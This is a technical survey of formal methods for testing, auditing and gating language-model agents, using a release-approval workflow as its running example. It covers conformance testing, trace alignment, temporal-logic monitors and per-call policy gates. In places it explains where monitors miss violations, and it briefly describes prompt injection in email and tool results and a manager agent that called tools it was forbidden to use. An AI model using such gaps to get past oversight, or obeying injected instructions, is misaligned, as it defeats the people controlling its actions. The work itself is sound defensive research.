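In the fourth step, an algorithm goes through the nine events in an order that respects causality. It keeps an event if it has already kept all of the event's causes and no input that directly conflicts with the event. If *approve* comes before *reject* in that order, the resulting test contains *edit*, *test*, *scan*, *approve* and *deploy*. If *reject* comes first, the test contains *edit*, *test*, *scan* and *reject*, followed by a second round of *edit*, *test* and *scan*. In both tests, the checks within a round remain unordered. If two *outputs* were in conflict, the algorithm would keep both, because the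 system chooses between them and the tester has to be ready for either.

The number of tests depends on how many inputs conflict, not on the amount of concurrency. The algorithm needs at most two passes per pair of conflicting inputs to include every event in at least one test. Increasing the number of checks from two to five grows the prefix from 9 events to 15, but two tests still cover it.

Tests that cover every event can still miss combinations of events. If two managers each approve or reject independently, one test in which both approve and another in which both reject cover all four events, but an agent that mishandles a split decision would pass both. Rodríguez and colleagues point to an unfolding with 2n events and on the order of 2ⁿ runs, even when runs that differ only in the order of independent events count as one. A tester can add tests for combinations that look risky, but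 ten independent decisions have 1,024 possible combinations.

The method also restricts which nets it accepts. A place may hold at most one mark, and two transitions with the same label may not be enabled at once. No loop may consist of outputs alone, since the tester would wait forever for the system to fall silent. An input and an output may not compete directly for the same mark. This excludes a common situation with agents, in which a user cancels an action just as the agent is about to carry it out.

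### Concurrency that must be kept and concurrency that may be ordered

The tests need a definition of conformance that accounts for partial orders. Ponce de León, Haar and Longuet first extended ioco to event structures in 2012 and named the new relation *co-ioco*. In the 2016 article, Ponce de León and colleagues define it by two conditions that must hold after every trace ω of the specification, where ω is now a partially ordered set of events.

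The first condition is that the implementation must accept every input that the specification accepts: poss(i after ω) ⊇ poss(s after ω), where poss denotes the possible inputs. Classical ioco instead assumes that the implementation accepts every input at all times. This condition avoids that assumption because many real systems don't satisfy it. For instance, a cash machine can't take a second card while it holds the first.

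The second condition, out(i after ω) ⊆ out(s after ω), resembles the one in ioco, except that an output is now the whole partially ordered set of events that the system produces before it falls silent, rather than a single event. The tester therefore waits for all outputs before sending the next input. In the release example, it waits for both the test and the scan before sending the approval. If it sent the approval after the test alone and the scan followed, it couldn't tell whether the scan would have happened without the approval.

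This version of co-ioco requires the implementation to preserve all concurrency in the specification. That is too strict for many specifications, whose writers left some events unordered only because the order didn't matter. The 2014 paper by Ponce de León and colleagues therefore distinguishes *strongly* concurrent events, which must remain independent, from *weakly* concurrent events, which may be ordered. An output of the implementation can then differ from a specified output by adding order between weakly concurrent events, as long as it preserves the specified causes and the strong concurrency.

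One example is a travel agency that sells tickets from one supplier and insurance from another. The choice of ticket must not influence the price of the insurance, so those events are strongly concurrent. The price of the insurance and the information about it come from the same supplier and are weakly concurrent, so the agency may always send the price first. But the agency should send the customer's data right after the login, and may not wait until the customer has chosen insurance. If an implementation orders a weakly concurrent input and output, the output has to come first.

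The table applies the definitions to the release system. The test and the scan are weakly concurrent in the second-to-last column and strongly concurrent in the last column.

| Behaviour of the release system | ioco | co-ioco, weak | co-ioco, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the two checks independently | conforms | conforms | conforms |
| Never starts the scan before the test has finished | conforms | conforms | fails |
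| Runs the test, then waits for a message before the scan | fails | fails | fails |
| Deploys without the scan | fails | fails | fails |
| Also accepts a request to postpone the release | conforms | conforms | conforms |
| Can't accept a rejection | excluded by assumption | fails | fails |

The weak reading is right for most release procedures, because the company only wants both checks done before the approval, but the case of the two reviewers requires the strong reading.

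The strong reading is difficult to test because an observer who sees the whole system from one point can't easily tell concurrent events from ordered ones. For this reason, Ponce de León and colleagues call their approach "mostly theoretical" in the 2016 article. Ponce de León had earlier listed the observability of concurrency among the unsolved questions. If a model requests the test and the scan in the same response, neither request can depend on the other's result. Requests in separate responses don't prove dependence, because the model may simply make one request at a time. Testing at several sites needs extra information about causes, and *Distributed Testing of Concurrent Systems*, by Ponce-de-León, Haar and Longuet, uses vector clocks for this.

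### What a test suite can prove

A *test suite* is a set of tests. It is *sound* if every system that fails it violates the specification, and *exhaustive* if every system that violates the specification fails it. A suite with both properties is *complete*, and passing it would prove that a system conforms to the specification.

Soundness is the easier property to obtain. A test suite is sound if each test contains only traces of the specification and keeps every output the specification allows after them. The tests derived from the release net meet both conditions. Ponce de León and colleagues work through eight implementations of the travel agency on paper, and two tests reject the five faulty ones and accept the three correct ones.

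A test suite is exhaustive only if every trace of the specification appears in some test. The release procedure allows any number of rejections, so an exhaustive suite for it is infinite. Suppose an agent handles the first rejection correctly but deploys its patch despite the second. The two tests above miss this because neither contains a second decision by the human.

The tester can unfold the loop further by using the *k-inclusion criterion*, under which an event becomes a cut-off only when k of its causes lead to the same marking. For the release net this gives 6k + 3 events and k + 1 tests, so k = 2 gives 15 events and three tests. One of these tests contains two rejections and catches the faulty agent, but an agent that gives in only after the third rejection still passes. No finite k removes the problem, because the tester doesn't know how long the system's memory is.

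People who verify properties of a known model prefer smaller prefixes. These stop after an event if any other part of the prefix has already reached the same marking, even if that part isn't among the event's causes. In testing, this can hide faults, because two histories that reach the same marking in the *specification* may leave the *implementation* in different states. Ponce de León and colleagues describe a system that accepts one particular input, gives a correct answer and then freezes. The smaller prefix stops right after this answer because another branch has already reached the same marking, so the system passes the resulting tests. The larger prefix continues and exposes the fault. However, larger prefixes can be exponentially bigger than smaller ones.

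A finite test suite can be complete if the tester knows a limit on the number of states in the implementation. *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (Bonifacio and Moura, 2019) constructs such suites for ioco and proves that, in the worst case, their size grows at least as fast as 1.61ᵐ, where m is the number of states in the largest implementation to be tested, so ten more states multiply this lower bound by about 117.

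This rules out a complete suite for a language-model agent. Its next call can depend on the entire conversation, so each conversation may put it in a different state. The gate for the simple release process, by contrast, stores one of seven markings, and its developers can read its code. Bonifacio and Moura show that when the tester knows the implementation's internal structure, an algorithm can check conformance in polynomial time, and in time proportional to the number of implementation states if the specification is fixed. *A Model-Based Testing Tool for Asynchronous Reactive Systems* (2020) presents a tool that implements this kind of check. The tool represents a complete suite as a finite automaton whose final states mark faults, and a system complies if none of its behaviours reaches one. Developers can therefore prove that the gate conforms, although they can only sample the behaviour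 of the agent behind it.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Under the definitions above, a system fails a test if *any* of its possible runs violates the specification. A language-model agent may act differently each time it runs the same test, so one run without a violation is weak evidence that it passes. Repeated runs can put a statistical limit on how often the agent violates the specification in that test.

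Suppose the agent violates the specification with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the probability of 299 clean runs would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. After 299 clean runs, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound on p after n clean runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for large n.

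| Clean runs, no violations | Upper limit on the violation rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Four runs per task, the number Cao and colleagues used on τ-bench, are thus too few to show much about any individual task. A single violation in 300 runs raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Even a limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because an agent that handles 10,000 releases a year could make 100 forbidden deployments without contradicting the test result.

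The limit applies only to tasks drawn from the same distribution as the test tasks. If the testers ran ordinary bug reports, the result doesn't cover reports written by an attacker, who will look for the rare text that causes a violation and reuse it. A new model version, a changed prompt or an additional tool also calls for new runs. If the checker detects only half of all violations, 300 clean runs support a limit of 2%, not 1%.

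Partially ordered tests save more runs when each test has to be repeated. Establishing a 1% limit separately for each of the 120 orders of five checks takes about 36,000 runs. A single partially ordered test takes 300 runs, with the order shuffled each time, but the limit then applies only to the average over all orders. The five results are independent in the specification, but testers still need to check whether the agent treats them that way, because a language model reads its input as a single sequence of text. Even if the results arrive together in one message, their position in it might affect what the model does next. If the agent makes a forbidden call whenever the results appear in one particular order and never otherwise, its average violation rate is 1 in 120, or 0.8%, and 300 shuffled runs would miss the fault with a probability of about 8%.

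### Use with language-model agents

Searches found no published work that tests a language-model agent against ioco or co-ioco, though some may exist. Several projects do something similar, in different ways.

Some researchers use an agent to test ordinary software. Salva and Taguelmimt (2025), in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, have agents test websites by following instructions in ordinary language, such as "Click on ALL NEWS". They model each test run with the same kind of inputs and outputs as in ioco. Their tests are inherently unsound, because an agent may misread an instruction or invent a step and so fail a correct website. To reduce these false failures, they check before each step that the page is ready for it, and afterwards that the page has changed. If either check fails, the verdict is "inconclusive" rather than "fail". They tried eight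 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and single out Llama 3.1 70B as having acceptable capabilities and highly consistent results over repeated runs. *iPanda* (2025) similarly uses an agent to write and run conformance tests for communication protocols.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) builds a graph of an agent's workflow from conversations with it. It then uses the graph to find messages that bring the agent to a step whose preconditions can be tested. The paper compares these messages to the input sequences that classical conformance testing uses to drive a system into a chosen state. But because the graph comes from the agent's own behaviour, a separate specification is needed to judge whether that behaviour is correct. If the agent always deploys without a scan, for example, the graph will include that as a normal route.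 *AgenTest* (2026) tests agents against business rules that it infers from the domain, and lists better validation of these rules as future work.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a stand-in that gives prepared responses, so the same test always runs the same way. The tests record traces and check them with automatic assertions. This approach suits the deterministic code around the model. A tester could have the stand-in request a deployment before the scan and check that the gate refuses it, without waiting for a real model to make that mistake. Measuring how often a real model would make it requires runs with that model.

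## How is a recorded trace compared with a Petri net?

After an agent has run, an auditor can compare its log with a Petri net of the permitted process. This is called *conformance checking*, and its methods come from *process mining*, the study of business processes through the event logs of their software. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) lists three main groups of techniques, based on replay, alignments or rules. All take a log and a model, and report where a trace departs from the model and how well it fits overall.

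### Replay

*Replay* fires the net's transitions in the order in which the log lists them. Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, described the method in the 2000s. If a transition lacks a mark, the algorithm adds one, counts it as missing and carries on, so a single fault doesn't end the comparison. At the end it counts the marks left over. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) gives the usual formula for the *fitness* of a trace:

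f = ½ (1 − m/c) + ½ (1 − r/p)

Here m is the number of missing marks, c the number consumed, r the number remaining and p the number produced. The initial mark counts as produced and the final mark as consumed.

Suppose a release is logged as *edit, test, deploy*. The edit and the test fire normally, leaving one mark in *tested* and one in *unscanned*. The deployment needs a mark in *approved*, so the algorithm adds it. In total, the run produces five marks and consumes four, with one missing and two left over, so f = ½(1 − 1/4) + ½(1 − 2/5) = 0.675. The auditor learns more from where the missing and leftover marks are than from the score. The missing mark in *approved* means the log contains no approval, and the leftover mark in *unscanned* means it contains no scan.

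The added marks can also hide faults. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) notes that they can leave several marks in a place even if the net normally allows only one. Suppose the release net sends the agent back to work after a rejection, and the log is *edit, test, reject, scan, edit, test, approve, deploy*. The human rejected the first patch before its scan had finished, so replay adds a mark in *scanned*. The late scan then puts another mark there, and the approval of the second patch consumes it. Replay therefore records no missing mark for that approval, even though nobody scanned the second patch, and the trace scores 0.91.

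*A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (Berti and van der Aalst, 2020) reports that replay was the standard method, but researchers abandoned it when alignments became available. Alignments give better explanations but are slow on large problems.

### Alignments and their costs

An *alignment* matches the trace to a complete run of the net, using three kinds of move. In a *synchronous move*, the log and the model take the same step. In a *log move*, the log contains an event that the model's run lacks. In a *model move*, the model takes a step that the log lacks. The symbol ≫ marks the side that stands still. This is the cheapest alignment for the trace above:

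| Log | edit | test | ≫ | ≫ | deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | edit | test | scan | approve | deploy |

Without the gaps, the top row must be the recorded trace, and the bottom row must be a firing sequence from the initial to the final marking. Under the standard costs, a synchronous move has cost 0 and any other move has cost 1, so this alignment has a total cost of 2. A model may also contain *silent* transitions, which never appear in a log and have negligible cost.

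Now suppose the trace is *edit, test, approve, scan, deploy*, so the human approved the release before the scan had finished. The trace and every complete run of the net have five events, so an alignment has as many log moves as model moves, and its cost is even. The order is wrong, so the cost can't be 0 and must be at least 2. Two alignments have this cost. One removes the early approval and inserts an approval after the scan. The other removes the late scan and inserts a scan before the approval. The search can return either one, although the first implies that the human approved too early and the second that the agent scanned too late.

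The table compares both methods on five traces.

| Recorded trace | Missing marks | Leftover marks | Fitness | Alignment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edit, test, scan, approve, deploy | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| edit, test, test, scan, approve, deploy | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| edit, test, scan, deploy | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 1 |
| edit, test, approve, scan, deploy | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 2 |
| edit, test, deploy | 1 | 2 | 0.68 | 2 |

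The cost does not measure severity. Deploying without approval has a cost of 1, the same as running an unnecessary second test. Approving too early has a cost of 2, the same as skipping both the scan and the approval.

The auditor can change the costs. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) explains that costs can depend on the activity and the transition, because some deviations are harmless and others have dramatic effects. If a missing approval costs 10, the third trace costs 10 and the second still costs 1. However, ten unnecessary tests now cost as much as an unapproved release. For the early approval, moving the approval would cost 11 and moving the scan still costs 2, so the search now always treats the scan as the misplaced step. An auditor who wants to know whether a human approved a release should therefore look for the missing-approval move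 and not rely on the total.

### Searching for the cheapest alignment

The usual algorithm first turns the trace into a chain-shaped net with one transition per event. It combines this net with the model into a *synchronous product*, which has one transition for every possible move. For *edit, test, deploy*, the product has three log moves, five model moves and three synchronous moves. The algorithm then searches for the lowest-cost path through the product's markings to the final one. Dijkstra's algorithm explores markings in order of their cost so far. A* also estimates the remaining cost, which lets it skip many markings that can't be on that path.

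The number of markings can grow very quickly in a model with a lot of concurrency. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that comparing a trace with a net is PSPACE-complete for nets that hold at most one mark per place, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. For nets without loops, it is still NP-complete. They had already shown that the comparison takes only polynomial time for models built by nesting blocks, such as sequences and parallel branches, if each activity appears only once. The release net has this form, so its audits stay manageable even with many checks.

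### What a sequential log hides

Logs usually list events in a single sequence, even if some were independent. The trace collector in *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), for instance, gives every event an increasing sequence number. If the test is number 2 and the scan is number 3, the numbers don't show whether the scan had to wait for the test. An ordinary alignment is also a sequence, so independent events can appear causally dependent, as Geurtjens and Lu (2025) point out in *FoldA*.

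Recording when each event starts and ends preserves more information. Siddiqui, van der Aalst and Schuster (2025), in *Computing Alignments for Partially-ordered Traces Through Petri Net Unfoldings*, put one event before another only if the first ended before the second started. Overlapping events stay unordered. Consider this release:

| Event | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| edit | 10:00 | 10:05 |
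| test | 10:06 | 10:12 |
| scan | 10:07 | 10:14 |
| approve | 10:13 | 10:15 |
| deploy | 10:16 | 10:17 |

Sorted by end time, the events form a correct sequence with an alignment cost of 0. But the human started the review before the scan finished, so *scan* and *approve* overlap and are unordered in the partially ordered trace, whereas the net requires *scan* to come before *approve*. The tool by Siddiqui and colleagues has a separate status for traces like this, which fit the model but have order deviations.

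Timestamps don't prove dependence, though. If the test had ended at 10:06 and the scan had started at 10:07, the trace would put the test first, and the tool would list a dependency that the net doesn't contain. Siddiqui and colleagues still interpret each dependency the tool lists as one event having led to the other.

### Partial-order alignments by unfolding

A *partial-order alignment* leaves moves unordered unless the log or the model orders them. For the trace *edit, test, deploy*, it shows the missing scan in parallel with the test. Earlier methods first found a sequential alignment and then reconstructed a partial order from it. Geurtjens and Lu show that this can go wrong. Suppose a company permits two procedures, one in which the test and scan are independent and another in which the scan must follow the test. A search that considers only sequences can match a trace with an overlapping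 test and scan to either procedure without deviations. If it picks the second, the reconstructed partial order shows a broken dependency, although the trace fits the first procedure perfectly.

Both 2025 papers avoid the intermediate sequence by unfolding the synchronous product directly. The two algorithms are nearly the same:

1. Build the synchronous product of the trace and the model, and add an end event that can occur only in the final marking.
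2. Start the unfolding from the initial marking and list the events that could come next.
3. Add the event whose history is cheapest, counting the event itself and all its causes.
4. Don't continue past an event if a cheaper history has already reached the same marking.
5. Stop at the end event. Its causes are the alignment, and any moves among them that don't depend on each other stay unordered.

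Each paper also has a version that, like A*, adds an estimate of the remaining cost in the third step.

Geurtjens and Lu tested FoldA on 24,250 traces from 485 artificial models, removing one event from each trace to create a deviation. They then used 13 pairs of real logs and models, from fields such as healthcare and banking, and six artificial benchmark logs with large models. They limited each trace to 100 seconds. The table gives median times in seconds for some of these pairs, counting only traces that finished.

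| Log | FoldA with estimate | A* | Dijkstra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.096 |
| BPI Challenge 2012 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.633 |
| BPI Challenge 2017 | 3.135 | 0.941 | 0.237 |
| Large benchmark (prEm6) | 5.456 | 0.115 | none finished |

A* needed 71% to 99% less time than FoldA on every dataset, although it usually queued more states. FoldA had extreme outliers and finished fewer than 700 of the 1,000 traces from the 2017 log. On the artificial models, nested choices slowed FoldA down more than concurrency did. The experiments used only sequential traces so that all three algorithms could run on the same data. They therefore show how much slower FoldA is, but not how much it helps when events overlap.

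Siddiqui and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They compared their unfolding algorithm with the earlier two-step method on eight generated models with 0% to 70% parallelism, using logs of 500 traces each. The methods took about the same time at 30% parallelism, and the unfolding with the estimate was the fastest at 70%. They also compared the methods on the 2012 log, which has 13,087 cases and records start and end times. On that log, the two-step method was faster for traces with few deviations, and the unfolding with the estimate did better only for traces with many deviations on the more complex of two models.

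These results are compatible because the two papers used different baselines. Unfolding can outperform the older way of computing partial-order alignments and still do worse than A* on sequential traces. Geurtjens and Lu, who say they developed the idea independently in 2024, object that Siddiqui and colleagues ignore the problem of the two procedures, and that they tested only one type of model, without loops, and a single real log. The second criticism is fair. The first applies partly to FoldA as well, because its cost function counts only moves, so two alignments that differ only in their dependencies have the same cost. Geurtjens and Lu leave better cost functions to future work.

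In *Complete and Interpretable Conformance Checking of Business Processes*, García-Bañuelos, van Beest and colleagues convert the log and the model into event structures, compare the two, and describe the differences in ordinary language instead of giving a single score. The descriptions cover both logged behaviour that the model forbids and allowed behaviour that never appears in the log.

### DECLARE

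A Petri net forbids everything it doesn't model. If the agent looks up a manual page during a release, the alignment contains a log move unless the net has a transition for it or the auditor filters such events out first. When only a few orderings matter, a *declarative* model is simpler, because it allows everything that its constraints don't forbid. The most common language for such models is DECLARE. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (2026) defines three of its constraints:

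- *Response(A, B)*: if A occurs, B must occur at some point afterwards.
- *Precedence(A, B)*: B can occur only if A has occurred before.
- *Succession(A, B)*: both of the above.

Four precedence constraints cover most of the release example: Precedence(edit, test), Precedence(test, approve), Precedence(scan, approve) and Precedence(approve, deploy). The trace with a repeated test satisfies all four. The trace with the early approval breaks only Precedence(scan, approve), and both traces without an approval break only Precedence(approve, deploy). The auditor can see which rule each trace breaks, and can therefore treat an unapproved deployment as serious without choosing weights.

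The trace *edit, test, deploy* also shows a gap in this specification. The missing scan violates no constraint, because a scan is required only before an approval, and no approval happened. Adding Precedence(scan, deploy) closes the gap. Comparing the trace with a Petri net reveals the missing scan without an extra rule, because a complete run of the net has to include a scan.

Precedence(approve, deploy) has the same problem with repetition as AgentLTL's Before condition, because one approval satisfies it for every later deployment. A stricter constraint, *alternate precedence*, requires a new approval before each deployment. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* warns that an earlier translation of DECLARE constraints into pieces of Petri nets is reliable only if no activity repeats. Agents often repeat calls, so an auditor can't assume that DECLARE models and Petri nets are interchangeable.

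### Process mining of agent traces

Little of this work covers language-model agents. Searches turned up no study that aligns an agent's tool calls with a prescribed Petri net. Elkoussy and Perez present AgentLTL as an adaptation of conformance checking to agents, but its specifications are logical rules rather than Petri nets. Most other studies instead derive a model from the traces. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026), a research agenda for process mining with agents, still lists suitable benchmarks among the field's needs.

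Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a calculator made of three agents 290 times on the same formula. One agent was supposed to split up expressions, another to calculate with tools, and a manager to delegate the work. The manager's instructions forbade it to call tools, but a graph mined from the logs showed that it called the arithmetic tools itself in most runs. In some runs the calculator agent also used the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula had none, because the model had added them. Giving the manager an explicitly empty tool list did not fully stop its calls, but stricter instructions did. Fournier and colleagues compared the graph with the instructions with some help from a language model, and did not compute an alignment. They describe the calculator as a toy example and call for tests on real applications.

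*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) derives a state machine from each of twelve public datasets. The machine's state is the most recent activity, and the machine allows a step if that step followed the same activity somewhere in the training traces. The machines had 7 to 43 states and reproduced nearly all unseen traces. On τ²-bench, one machine fitted the traces of four language models perfectly, which suggests that the tools and tasks shape the order of activities more than the choice of language model does. Standard process-mining algorithms also achieved high fitness, but often with process models that allow almost any order, so high fitness against them gives little information about a trace.

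The machines by Cho and colleagues are stricter and rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled traces in the datasets tested. But they are learned from an agent's own behaviour, so they can't replace a specification. Suppose the training data contains both correct orders of the release, one with the approval directly after the scan and the other with it directly after the test. The machine accepts *edit, test, approve, deploy* because each transition appears in the training data, even though nobody scanned the patch. An alignment with the release net shows the missing scan as one deviation.

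Any audit also depends on whether the agent performed the actions recorded for it. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of τ-bench airline runs from HAL, a leaderboard for agents. To score a run, the grader resets the database and replays the reference actions through the same function that executes the agent's calls. This function adds every action to one list, which HAL stores as the agent's own. As a result, 68% of the records contain actions by the grader. In 58 of them, the agent made no tool calls, but the record shows the complete reference sequence. An alignment would attribute the grader's actions to the agent, so an auditor first has to match the recorded actions with the agent's calls in the raw log.

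## How does a monitor check ordering rules one call at a time?

An auditor can align a finished trace with a model, but a gate has to decide on each call when the agent proposes it. *Runtime verification* means checking a run against a formal rule while the run is still going on. Past-time temporal logic is a common notation for ordering rules. A monitor can evaluate its operators at every event without waiting because they depend only on what has happened so far, whereas AgentLTL's F operator depends on later events.

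### Previously, once and since

Past-time temporal logic adds three operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". In the definitions below, φ and ψ stand for any conditions, such as "this event is a test".

- *previously* φ holds if φ held at the event just before this one. It is false at the first event.
- *once* φ holds if φ holds now or held at some earlier event.
- φ *since* ψ holds if ψ holds now or held at some earlier event, and φ has held at every event after that one, including the present one.

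In this notation, the rule that a deployment needs an earlier test is deploy → once test. The rule is too weak if the agent can edit its patch again after testing it. Suppose each edit voids the earlier test. The rule then becomes

deploy → (¬edit since test)

The definition of *since* refers to the whole past, but the monitor doesn't have to reread the trace. Let Sᵢ be the value of "φ since ψ" at event i, with S₀ = false. Then

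Sᵢ = ψᵢ or (φᵢ and Sᵢ₋₁)

φ *since* ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ *since* ψ held one step earlier. *Once* ψ is the special case in which φ is always true. The monitor stores one truth value per operator and updates it at each event. The table shows these values for the trace *edit, test, edit, deploy*, which leaves out the scan and the approval for brevity.

| Event | test now | no edit now | no edit since test | once test | deploy → (¬edit since test) |
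|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. edit | false | false | false | false | holds |
| 2. test | true | true | true | true | holds |
| 3. edit | false | false | false | true | holds |
| 4. deploy | false | true | false | true | **broken** |

The monitor fires at the deployment. The second edit made *since* false, and only another test could have made it true again. The monitor wouldn't fire under the weaker rule with *once*, because a test did happen at some point.

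A single formula can cover the whole release:

deploy → (¬edit since (approve ∧ (¬edit since test) ∧ (¬edit since scan)))

The rule requires that a human approved the deployment, that no edit followed the approval, and that the test and the scan were both up to date when the human approved. The monitor stores three truth values, one for each *since* in the rule, however long the run gets. In the trace *edit, test, approve, scan, deploy*, the scan comes after the approval, so a gate with this rule refuses the deployment.

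The formula still lets the agent deploy twice on one approval. A rule for single-use approvals has to require that no deployment has happened since the approval, but the event under review is itself a deployment. The operator *previously* solves this by evaluating the condition one step earlier:

deploy → previously ((¬edit ∧ ¬deploy) since approve)

Without *previously*, this rule would forbid every deployment.

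### Adding data and time

So far, an approval of one release would also count for another. *Metric first-order temporal logic*, or MFOTL, has variables for values, as AgentLTL does, and adds time limits to the operators. The following rule ties an approval to one release, r, and to 24 hours:

∀r: deploy(r) → once[≤ 24 h] approve(r)

If a human approves release 7 at 9:00 on Monday, the agent may deploy release 7 until 9:00 on Tuesday, but the approval does not cover release 8. Developers can also use a fingerprint computed from the patch as the identifier r. Any edit to the patch then changes r, and the old approval no longer applies.

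For this rule, the monitor stores the time of the latest approval for each release and can delete an entry after 24 hours. With 500 approvals a day, it never holds more than about 500 entries. Without the time limit, the number of entries would grow with each newly approved release. A limit on the total amount transferred within five minutes takes more memory than a single running total, because the monitor has to store the amount and time of each transfer to know when to drop it from the total.

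In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) write ordering rules for a simulated agent that organises medical evacuations. Before the agent opens a route by which a casualty's record could reach a partner organisation, someone must have authorised that release for that casualty and partner. One call can make several facts true at once, for instance by moving a record and opening a channel. A monitor that treats these facts as successive steps distorts its time windows without any sign of the mistake, so Kekatos and colleagues give all the facts from one call the same timestamp.

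### What a finite trace can settle

A monitor only ever sees the beginning of a run. Whether that is enough depends on the rule.

| Rule | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment without an earlier approval | yes, at the deployment | no |
| An announcement happens at some point | no | yes, at the announcement |
| Every deployment is eventually announced | no | no |
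| Every deployment is announced within 24 hours | yes, after 24 hours | no |

A rule is a *safety* property if every run that breaks it does so within a finite number of calls, in a way that no later call can fix. The rule that every deployment is eventually announced is not a safety property, because the agent could still announce a deployment later. The monitor can't confirm the rule either, because the agent may deploy again. If the rule sets a deadline for each announcement, the monitor can detect a violation when a deadline passes without one.

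A monitor can give a final verdict on a past-time condition at each event, because nothing that happens later can change whether an approval came before a deployment. Kekatos and colleagues use only past-time rules and conditions on the current state, so their monitor never revises a verdict. These rules cannot express the requirement that a casualty eventually reach a surgical facility.

A monitor can reach more verdicts if it has information beyond the trace. Once a run has ended, an auditor can count every missing announcement as a violation. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes *predictive* runtime verification, which uses a model of the system to rule out events that are no longer possible and so reach verdicts from shorter traces. In the version of the release net where a rejection ends the run, a predictive monitor can determine as soon as the release is rejected that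 the agent will never deploy it.

### What a gate can enforce

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that monitors can enforce only safety properties if they work by watching a program's steps and terminating the program before a forbidden one. If no finite trace refutes a rule, no step gives the monitor a reason to stop the program.

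A gate that refuses a call and lets the agent continue is more flexible. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models monitors that can suppress actions and insert new ones, which lets them enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. For example, a gate could ensure that every deployment is announced by holding the deployment until the agent also requests the announcement, then letting both through. This may not work with a language model, which often needs the result of one call before it writes the next. If the agent waits for the deployment to finish before announcing it, and the gate waits for the announcement, neither can proceed. The gate could avoid this deadlock by making the announcement itself, but it would need a prepared text.

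Both models assume that the monitor can stop any action it sees. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2013) separates the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor that works by stopping actions can enforce a safety property only if every violation happens at an event it can prevent. The 24-hour deadline for announcements fails this condition because the violation happens when time runs out, which the monitor can't prevent.

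In the release example, the gate controls the agent's tool calls but not the human, so it can't enforce a rule against approving a patch before the scan has passed. The long formula above instead makes this requirement a condition on the deployment. The human can still approve too early, but that approval has no effect. Similarly, the gate can block a deployment from starting during a release freeze, but it can't stop someone from declaring a freeze while a deployment is running.

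### Engines that check each call separately

Many tools for controlling agents evaluate only the pending call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines each rule as a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. Kekatos and colleagues list AgentSpec among the tools that check each call separately and so can't detect a violation when every call is acceptable on its own.

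The gate in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) extracts all text from a call's arguments, scans it for 22 suspicious patterns and then checks the arguments against rules about what form they may take. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. The gate blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues compiled from known techniques, and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries with an "or" in their conditions. AEGIS counts an agent's recent requests to limit their rate, but its content checks don't depend on earlier calls.

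*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks only a call's tool name and arguments, but its policy can change during a run. In one example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a particular email. The policy at first permits only a search for that email. The email contains a request to send a summary of recent messages over Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes an update that permits reading email and posting to Slack. When a tool returns the user's Slack name, another update allows posts only to that name.

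The updates are risky because tool results can contain an attacker's instructions. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can be satisfied. An update takes effect automatically unless it adds permissions, in which case someone has to approve it, unless developers have configured the system to accept or reject all such updates. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the Agent Security Bench. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

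Progent's current policy serves as its memory, which is enough for some ordering rules. For example, an update could permit deployment after the tests pass, and another could withdraw that permission after a new edit. However, the solver checks only whether an update adds permissions. If the language model doesn't withdraw the permission, the old policy stays in force and the agent can deploy the untested patch. A rule with *since* doesn't depend on a language model to detect the edit.

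### Temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents, and its gateway stands between agents and their tools. The gateway can check each request against rules written in Cedar, a language for access rules. This feature became generally available in March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A Cedar rule always gives the same answer to the same request. In August, AWS added *temporal policies*, which can also refer to earlier events. They are written in a new AWS language, Dogwood. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Dogwood's operators are built on a subset of MFOTL.

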